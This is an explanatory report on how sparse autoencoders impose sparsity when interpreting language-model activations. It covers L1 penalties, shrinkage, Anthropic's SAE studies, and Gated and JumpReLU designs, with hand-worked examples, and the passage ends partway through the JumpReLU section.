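# Sparsity mechanisms in sparse autoencoders

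## Polysemantic neurons and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name. The sparsity mechanism is the part of the SAE that keeps the number of active directions small. It can be built in several ways, and the choice affects which directions the SAE learns.

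A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. Each of the model's layers then computes new lists from earlier ones by multiplying, adding and applying a simple nonlinear function. Researchers call the list at one layer for one token (or, in an image model, for one patch of the image) an activation vector, and each position in the list a neuron. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so it has a length and a direction.

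### Neurons with several meanings

Reading an activation vector one neuron at a time sometimes works. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to dog heads in any pose. But it also describes a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three had something in common, the researchers generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared shape.

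A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers now dispute how typical such neurons are of whole networks, but where they occur, they slow analysis. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

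The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a network represents a feature, meaning a concept or property of the input, as a direction in activation space, and not necessarily as a single neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more if they may overlap slightly. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature then looks like weak activity in features whose directions overlap with its own. If most features are absent most of the time, though, overlapping features are rarely active together and interference does little harm.

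In the simplest case, two features share one number, which feature A pushes up and feature B pushes down. When A is present alone with strength 0.8, the number is 0.8, and when B is present alone with strength 0.5, it is −0.5. Treating positive values as A and negative values as B recovers both features unless they coincide. In that case the number is 0.3, which this rule decodes as a weak A and no B. If each feature occurs independently on one token in a hundred, they coincide on only one in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the two features become rarer, the unexplained share of their variance shrinks towards zero under this kind of nonlinear rule, while any purely linear rule leaves at least half of it unexplained.

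Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ordinary training can produce such arrangements. They generated 20 artificial features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to compress them into about five numbers and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones, first as opposite pairs like A and B and then in more intricate arrangements. A version without the final nonlinear step never did this, however rare the features were.

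That is good evidence that superposition can happen, but the networks were tiny and the features invented. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since made some of the toy results rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight when features are very sparse. These proofs also concern simple autoencoders, so it remains unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

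A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that features can be at right angles to one another but rotated away from the neurons, in which case every neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a different example, with four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on for the first feature alone, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition.

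An SAE searches for directions, and features that are in superposition or merely rotated still have directions of their own to find. In the one-neuron example, an SAE can't separate the two features because the neuron's output is the same for both.

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

Write x for an activation vector. An SAE processes it in three steps, and training compares the result with the original:

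- Encoder: s = W(x − b) + c
- Sparsity rule: f = R(s)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ
- Squared reconstruction error: ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ at each position

The hidden units of the SAE are called latents, and their number m is its width. The encoder gives each latent a score, an entry of s, which is high when x lines up with the latent's row in the weight matrix W. The vectors b and c are learned offsets that are the same for every input. The sparsity rule R sets most scores to zero and keeps the rest, sometimes after adjusting them. A latent is active if its value in f is above zero. Each latent has a decoder direction d, usually of length 1, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by the latent's value in f.

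The simplest choice for R is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On its own it is a weak sparsity rule because it keeps even small positive scores. Training gradually adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary to reduce the error over a very large number of activation vectors. Nobody supplies a list of concepts, so any meaning the latents have comes from the data and the pressure towards sparsity.

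### Two tokens and six directions

This report uses one made-up example, small enough to work by hand, to illustrate every mechanism. Its dictionary has six unit directions, all at right angles, in a six-dimensional space. The offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same six directions, so each score is the component of x along that direction. For the token "the", the scores are 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. For "Canada", they are 5.0, 4.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.

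The directions are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error is the sum of the squares of the values the sparsity rule leaves out. Keeping only the strongest latent for "the" leaves out 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

| Latents kept, strongest first | Squared error for "the" | Squared error for "Canada" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.30 | 49.66 |
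| 1 | 0.30 | 24.66 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 8.66 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

One latent very nearly accounts for "the", whereas "Canada" needs four before the error becomes comparably small.

Real dictionaries are far wider than this, and wider than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Once the latents outnumber the dimensions, their directions must overlap. The arithmetic above then no longer holds exactly, because the error added by leaving out one latent depends on which others remain.

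### Why a small error is not enough

An SAE can have a very low reconstruction error without having found the right directions. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens in autoencoders with no nonlinear step. The output of such an autoencoder depends only on the product of the encoder and decoder matrices, so multiplying the code by any invertible matrix and putting the inverse of that matrix into the decoder leaves the output unchanged. The autoencoder therefore learns the subspace along which the data vary most, but not any particular set of directions within it.

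The same thing happens in the example. Replacing the first two directions, d₁ and d₂, with the two diagonals between them, (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2, changes the first two scores for "the" from 3.0 and 0.4 to about 2.40 and 1.84, and those for "Canada" from 5.0 and 4.0 to about 6.36 and 0.71. If d₁ and d₂ each stood for a concept, the new latents stand for mixtures of the two. This mixing can't be detected from the error, which is zero before and after the replacement when all the latents are available.

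A ReLU blocks some of these swaps because it sets negative scores to zero, but a wide dictionary makes them possible again. For any set of perpendicular directions that fills the space, the SAE can have two latents per direction, one pointing forwards and one backwards. One latent of each pair then records x's component along that direction, whatever its sign, so the reconstruction is perfect. This works for every rotation of the directions, meaningful or not, and leaves up to half the latents active on every token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that an SAE trained without a sparsity term could reconstruct its input without separating any meaningful features.

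Requiring few active latents breaks the tie in favor of the original directions. Suppose the squared error on each token may be at most 0.5. With the original directions, "the" needs one latent and "Canada" needs four, for a total of five. With the diagonals, "the" needs two and "Canada" still needs four, for a total of six.

However, these directions give a sparser code only in comparison with the diagonals. A dictionary with one direction pointing straight at "the" and another pointing straight at "Canada" would need only one latent per token, but it would explain nothing. Tillmann (2014) notes in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that the problem becomes trivial in this way unless there are more examples than directions. In practice there are far more examples, and Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors.

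### Sparse coding

The use of sparsity to find meaningful directions is much older than the study of language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a recent audit of SAE latents, traces it to work on vision in the 1990s. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to know why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and chose the patterns and weights to minimise a cost with two parts:

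cost = squared reconstruction error + λ × Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here aᵢ is the weight on pattern i, σ is a scaling constant, and S is a function that grows as a weight moves away from zero. λ sets how much sparseness counts relative to accuracy. The three functions tried for S, including the absolute value, all gave similar results.

The method learned 192 patterns from 16 × 16-pixel patches, and nearly all were localised, oriented edges much like those the cortical cells prefer. Principal component analysis, the standard method of finding the directions along which data vary most, gives patterns spread across the whole patch. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) argue that it fails to find localised edges because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while a line or an edge is a relation among at least three.

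The more informative test here used artificial images that the researchers had built from known sparse parts. The method recovered those parts even when they overlapped. For photographs and language models, nobody has a list of the correct parts to check the results against.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) later proved, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, that this kind of recovery can be guaranteed under certain conditions. They assumed that each data point is a sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of m, and that no two different sums of that kind give the same point. Then, with enough suitably varied data, any dictionary that reproduces every point exactly with at most k directions must match the original, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

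"Enough" can mean a very large number of examples, though. One version of the theorem holds given k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k directions. That is 45 examples for m = 6 and k = 2, but about 4 × 10³⁰ for a dictionary of 4,096 directions and k = 10. This bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller sample may be enough. Still, no SAE is trained on a sample close to the bound, and no SAE reconstructs its data exactly. The theorem gives a reason to expect sparsity to help, but it cannot show that any particular SAE's latents are correct.

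### Measuring the result

Since an SAE gives up some accuracy for sparsity, researchers report at least one number for each. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean. With the error limit of 0.5, the running example has one active latent on "the" and four on "Canada", so its average L0 is 2.5. The total squared error is 0.46 and the total squared distance from the mean is 11.79, so explained variance is about 96%. Olshausen and Field's error was 10% of the image variance, which is an explained variance of 90%.

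Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. Sparse probing is one attempt to measure this. The researcher takes a concept with known labels, such as whether a text is in French, and tries to predict the label from a handful of latents. If one or a few latents predict it well, the SAE has isolated the concept to that extent. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single figure that would sum up an SAE's quality, as test loss does for most of machine learning, but by 2023 they had found none that satisfied them. The lack of such a figure makes it harder to compare sparsity mechanisms.

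### Why SAEs do not simply minimise the count

The most direct way to ask for sparsity is to ask for the fewest active latents that keep the error within a set limit:

minimise the number of nonzero entries in f, subject to ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable error. In the running example this is easy. One sorts the scores and keeps the strongest until the error is low enough.

Sorting latents by score can fail to find the best set when their directions overlap. For example, the unit directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) have scores of 3, 3 and 4 for the activation vector (3, 3, 0), so the third latent ranks first. Yet the first two reproduce the vector exactly, while any pair that includes the third leaves a squared error of at least 1.8, whatever the strengths. Being sure of the best set may require comparing whole combinations, and there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to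 choose 10 latents from 4,096.

The task, known as the sparse approximation problem, is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Tillmann proved that learning the dictionary is also NP-hard, even when it has no more directions than the space has dimensions. He also showed, under a somewhat stronger assumption, that no fast method can guarantee a solution within even a quite large factor of the sparsest one.

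These results describe the worst case. When the directions overlap little enough and the solution is sparse enough, fast methods find the best answer. Some add one direction at a time, and others minimise the sum of the strengths instead of the count. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods on their language model before settling on an SAE, whose encoder computes every score in one pass without searching. They chose it partly for its speed on billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. A network's layers do not solve hard search problems, so an encoder of similar power seemed more suitable.

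The count of active latents also causes a problem in training the encoder. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The second latent on "the", for example, has a strength of 0.4. Reducing it to 0.39 changes the error slightly, but the latent is still active, so the count stays the same. The slope of the count is therefore zero until the strength reaches zero, where the count drops by one in a single step and has no slope. As a result, the gradient doesn't reflect the reduction in the count that would come from switching the latent off.

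Sparsity mechanisms get around this obstacle. An L1 penalty, for instance, replaces the number of active latents with the sum of their activations, which does have a slope. Other designs approximate a slope for the step function, or fix the number of active latents beforehand and train on the reconstruction error.

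## The L1 penalty: Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder

One of the three cost functions that Olshausen and Field tried in 1996 was the absolute value of each weight. An SAE's activations are never negative, so this cost, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ. In autumn 2023, two groups published work that applied SAEs with this penalty to language models. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a very small model in detail. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied somewhat larger public models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

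### Anthropic's model and training loss

Both groups studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the predictions is nearly linear and so easy to calculate.

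Anthropic's researchers then ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile and recorded the MLP neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion activation vectors. They trained the SAE on just over 8 billion of these, using each one once. Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons.

The sparsity rule is a plain ReLU, and the pressure towards sparsity comes from the training loss, averaged over the data:

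loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Lowering an activation by 0.01 always reduces the second term by 0.01λ, whether the activation was 0.4 or 4.0, so the term's gradient pushes every active latent towards zero with the same strength. A latent stays active only if turning it off would increase the reconstruction error by more than it would reduce the penalty.

This loss has a loophole, because the reconstruction depends only on the product of each activation and its decoder direction. Suppose a latent has an activation of 3.0 and a direction of length 1. Making the direction 1,000 times longer and the activation 1,000 times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty from 3λ to 0.003λ. If training did this to every latent, the penalty would almost vanish without switching any latents off. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every decoder direction at length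 1, and Cunningham and colleagues normalised theirs for the same reason.

### Comparing latents with neurons

Adam Jermyn of the Anthropic team scored a random set of 162 latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from each one's full range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples. The score, out of 14, reflected his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the effect on the model's predictions. The median for neurons was 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. The median for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

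A single rater from the team that built the SAE gave the scores. The sample also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents, which never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. But those are only 11% of the dictionary, too few to account for a gap between 0 and 12.

The team also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each latent or neuron and use it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

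A control experiment showed that a high automated score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. These latents had a higher median score for predicting activations than those from the real model. Many of them fired on one particular token, which is easy to describe and predict. Jermyn's ratings, which took account of the latents' effects on the model's predictions, were higher for the real model's latents.

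### A latent for Arabic script

The team studied a few latents in more detail, choosing ones whose meaning a computer could check. One, A/1/3450, responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5, so weak activations are a much less reliable sign of Arabic than strong ones.

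No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the latent does. The latent's direction has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates most with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The researchers searched the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron and found only one containing Arabic script across all neurons.

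To test whether the model uses this direction, they also subtracted the latent's contribution from the MLP, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which had the same training data but a different random initialization, had a latent whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. The latent still doesn't match Arabic script perfectly. It missed five examples of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different latent fired on them.

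The team chose this latent because it was easy to check, so it may not be typical. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and found that about 92% of its latents' directions were spread over more than ten neurons, while 4% corresponded to a single neuron. Spread-out directions are therefore common, at least in models of this size.

To measure how much of the MLP's effect the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. An SAE with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. The team regards these percentages as overestimates because the baseline, a model with its MLP disabled, is especially poor.

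### The parallel study on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues used the public models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output. Training used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

They scored their latents automatically. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each latent from a few passages, GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In the early layers, latents scored far higher on average than individual neurons, random directions, or directions found by principal or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Individual scores were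 also modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Another experiment tested the effect of the penalty itself. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied latent activations from that run into the original run until the prediction changed to "Vanessa". This required copying fewer SAE latents than principal components. An SAE trained without the penalty (λ = 0) did not show this advantage, which is good evidence that the penalty improved the directions the SAE learned as well as reducing the number of active latents.

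However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised its perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

### Why the penalty shrinks activations

Part of this loss follows directly from the L1 penalty. Take a latent whose direction is at right angles to all the others, so that its cost does not depend on theirs. Let s be the strength of the activation vector along that direction, and z the activation that the SAE gives the latent. The cost is

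(s − z)² + λz

Its slope with respect to z is −2(s − z) + λ, which is zero when z = s − λ/2. If s is less than λ/2, this value is negative, which a latent can't be, and the lowest cost is at z = 0. The best activation is therefore

z = s − λ/2 if s is above λ/2, and z = 0 otherwise.

The penalty switches off latents weaker than λ/2, as intended, but it also reduces the rest by λ/2. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. A ReLU encoder produces exactly this rule if training sets its offset c to −λ/2, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their learned offsets were always negative. Because the same offset determines both which latents are active and how much strength they lose, a ReLU cannot switch off weak latents without also shrinking the others.

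In the running example, λ = 1 subtracts 0.5 from every score. For "the", the strongest latent falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and the others fall to zero, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. For "Canada", the scores of 5.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5 become 4.5, 3.5, 2.0 and 1.0, and the 0.4 becomes 0. The error is 4 × 0.25 + 0.16 = 1.16, for a total of 1.71 across both tokens. The same five latents at full strength would leave an error of only 0.46. Shrinkage therefore lowers the explained variance from about 96% to about 85% without making the code sparser.

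It also changes the proportions between latents. The strongest latent on "Canada" loses a tenth of its strength and the weakest active latent loses a third, so the ratio between them grows from 3.3 to 4.5.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant loss and looked for it in Pythia-70M. In five of the model's six layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors. The shrunken "Canada" is 87% as long as its original. Length is an imperfect measure because omitting latents also shortens a reconstruction, but in "Canada" the omitted latent accounts for less than 1% of the length.

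The effect was already familiar from the Lasso, a method of linear regression with an L1 penalty. One remedy for the Lasso is to use the penalty to select variables, then refit their coefficients without it. Wright and Sharkey did something similar. They froze the encoder so that the same latents stayed active, gave each latent a scaling factor, and retrained the decoder without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and removed about 24% of the increase in perplexity.

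In the running example, undoing shrinkage would remove 73% of the error. But that dictionary has exactly the right directions, whereas in a real one some directions are missing or misplaced, which rescaling can't repair. Rescaling also corrects shrinkage imperfectly, because a latent that has lost 0.5 needs a factor of 1.2 when its activation is 2.5 and 1.5 when it is 1.0. The 9% may therefore understate the harm from shrinkage.

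The derivation also predicts that a latent's shrinkage should not depend on how often it fires. Wright and Sharkey found that latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, which the derivation does not explain.

### Choosing λ

A researcher who wants a certain number of active latents cannot set it directly with an L1 penalty. The number depends on how many scores happen to exceed λ/2, as the running example shows:

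| λ | Active on "the" | Active on "Canada" | Average L0 | Total squared error | Error of the same latents at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18.71 | 2.71 |

Raising λ from 1 to 2 removes no latents but more than triples the error. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If every score were twice as large, λ = 1 would leave three latents active on "the" and five on "Canada", as λ = 0.5 does now.

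Anthropic later rescaled its activation vectors to a standard average length so that λ would mean the same thing for different models, but this did not make L0 predictable. The April 2024 *Circuits Updates* reports SAEs with 131,072 latents, all trained with λ = 5. The average L0 was about 39 on the MLP of a one-layer model, 70 on an MLP in a four-layer model, and 33 on the four-layer model's residual stream. L0 can also change when the loss hardly does. In one case, halving the number of latents and doubling the training time changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%.

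In practice, researchers train several SAEs with different values of λ and compare them. When Cunningham and colleagues did this, they found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They had hoped to find a natural stopping point, where further sparsity would suddenly make reconstruction much worse. They took its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into sparse parts.

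### Strong activations cost more than weak ones

The L1 penalty increases in proportion to how strongly each latent fires, whereas a count of active latents treats them all equally. One latent at 5.0 adds as much to the penalty as ten at 0.5. This can affect which directions the SAE learns, as well as how strongly its latents fire.

The diagonals (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 from the previous section illustrate this. With a limit on the error, counting active latents favoured the original directions over these mixtures. At λ = 1, the L1 loss on the two tokens together is 15.21 with the original directions and about 14.11 with the diagonals, even though the diagonals activate six latents and the originals five. The reduction comes from "Canada", where d₁ and d₂ are both strong. Their scores there, 5.0 and 4.0, add up to 9.0, but the diagonal scores of 6.36 and 0.71 add up to only 7.07.

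The result depends on how often the two directions are strong together. If the data contained three tokens like "the" for every one like "Canada", the original directions would have the lower loss. The L1 penalty can therefore find the right directions when features rarely occur together, but it is less reliable when they often do.

One response is to use a penalty that behaves more like a count of active latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describes a test of the penalty (A/B) tanh(Bz), where A and B are constants. It rises as steeply as an L1 penalty near zero and then levels off. With A = B = 1, activations of 0.4, 1.5 and 5.0 receive penalties of about 0.38, 0.91 and 1.00, so shrinking a strong activation barely reduces its penalty.

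The new SAEs did better on the usual measures, preserving more of the model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret, which shows that a better trade-off between error and L0 does not guarantee more meaningful latents. Many more latents fired frequently, some on over 10% of tokens, and the team could not correct this by adjusting the penalty. The researchers suspected that penalizing strong activations might be useful in some way, although the simplest version of that idea did not fit their results.

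### Claude 3 Sonnet and after

The largest test of the L1 recipe was on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. They kept the ReLU, the squared error and the L1 penalty, with λ = 5.

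The main change was in how they closed the rescaling loophole. They let the decoder directions have any length, but multiplied each activation by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty:

penalty = λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Making a direction 1,000 times longer and its activation 1,000 times smaller no longer changes the penalty. The team that developed this version considered it the most important improvement to its training method since 2023.

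On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. For 82% of the latents they checked in the smallest SAE, no neuron in the preceding layers correlated with the latent above 0.3. This extends the 2023 finding to a much larger model. However, 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

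Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage "significantly harms sparse autoencoder performance", regardless of how many latents an SAE has. They also noticed that setting very weak activations to zero could make a latent's meaning more specific without adding much error. This removes weak activations without changing the strength of the rest, which a ReLU with an L1 penalty cannot do.

Several designs published in 2024 made this separation part of the SAE. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used one part of the encoder to choose the active latents and another to estimate their strengths. OpenAI's TopK design keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and needs no L1 penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies it to GPT-4 with 16 million latents. When Anthropic tried both designs, each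 gave a significantly better trade-off between error and L0 than the company's standard L1 recipe, and the two performed about equally well.

Anthropic then moved to JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and any score above it passes through unchanged. Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2025) pairs JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, a type of penalty that had produced uninterpretable latents when used with a plain ReLU a year earlier. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to a widely used software library, lists JumpReLU as a state-of-the-art design but warns that it may be trickier to train than designs with a fixed budget.

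## Learned thresholds: the Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

A ReLU encoder uses a single offset to determine both whether a latent is active and how strongly. In their April 2024 paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the problem with this using an imaginary feature that is present on half of all inputs. When it is present, its latent's scores average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features produces scores around 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

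With a cutoff at 0, the latent fires on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Raising the cutoff to 1 reduces this to 16%, but a ReLU then also subtracts 1 from every score above the cutoff, so a typical activation falls from 2 to 1. Doubling every activation restores the average but also doubles the differences between activations, so a score of 2.5 becomes an activation of 3. The latent therefore needs one number for the cutoff and another for the amount subtracted from the score.

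### Two paths through the encoder

The Gated SAE computes two scores for each latent. In the notation used so far, with wᵢ for the latent's row of encoder weights:

- Gate: gᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ
- Strength: mᵢ = ρᵢ wᵢ·(x − b) + c′ᵢ
- Activation: fᵢ = mᵢ if gᵢ and mᵢ are both above zero, and 0 otherwise

The two paths share the same row of encoder weights and differ only in their offsets, cᵢ and c′ᵢ, and in the positive scaling factor ρᵢ. The design therefore needs only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU SAE, rather than a second full set of encoder weights.

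The L1 penalty applies to the gate alone. This creates a difficulty, because the reconstruction depends on the gate only through an on/off step, which has no useful slope. The penalty would push every gate score down and nothing would push it back up. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, which uses the positive gate scores as if they were activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of the positive gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

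The last two terms are the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE, so the gate learns which latents to activate in the same way, and its values still shrink. But the SAE's output takes its activation strengths from the other path, which only the first term trains. The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's shrunken values do not distort the dictionary.

In the running example with λ = 1, the gate subtracts 0.5 from each score. This leaves one positive gate score on "the" and four on "Canada". The strength path subtracts nothing and outputs 3.0 for "the" and 5.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5 for "Canada". The total squared error is 0.46, compared with 1.71 for the ReLU SAE with the same five latents.

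### How much the gate helps

The researchers compared the two designs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Google's Gemma-7B. The extra reconstruction means a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute to train, so they gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. As in Anthropic's 2023 study, they measured how much of the model's performance the reconstruction preserves, on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%.

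After layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with an average L0 of 12.3 preserved 97.14%, while a ReLU SAE needed an L0 of 27.8 to preserve 97.15%. The Gated reconstructions were almost exactly the right size, while the ReLU ones were about 12% too small. The Gated SAE also needed about half as many active latents at many other sites. However, some ReLU SAEs trained badly. After layer 6, at least 61% of the latents in each ReLU SAE were dead, so the comparison there reflects more than shrinkage.

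As with Anthropic's figures, the poor baseline makes the 97% look better than it is. Using either reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from 2.54 to 3.03.

In *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to standard SAEs*, Cunningham and Conerly attributed the gains of designs like this one mainly to reduced shrinkage. An experiment by Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggests that this explains only a small part of the gains. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of trained ReLU SAEs and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the Gated SAE, so the Gated SAE must also have learned better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both.

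Another test separated the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary. The researchers discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose latents from each dictionary. Dictionaries from Gated SAEs had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best ReLU dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from an encoder that makes better use of the dictionary, and less from better dictionary directions.

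The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability. They also acknowledged that deleting the ReLU SAE's many weak activations after training might narrow the gap in sparsity.

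### JumpReLU and the direct L0 penalty

Because the two paths share their weights, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on the strength score. A latent is active when mᵢ is above θᵢ = c′ᵢ − ρᵢcᵢ and outputs zero otherwise. In the running example, θ is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. This function was named JumpReLU in 2019 work on defending networks against adversarial attacks.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, dropped the separate gate and trained the thresholds directly. Each latent has a positive threshold of its own:

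fᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

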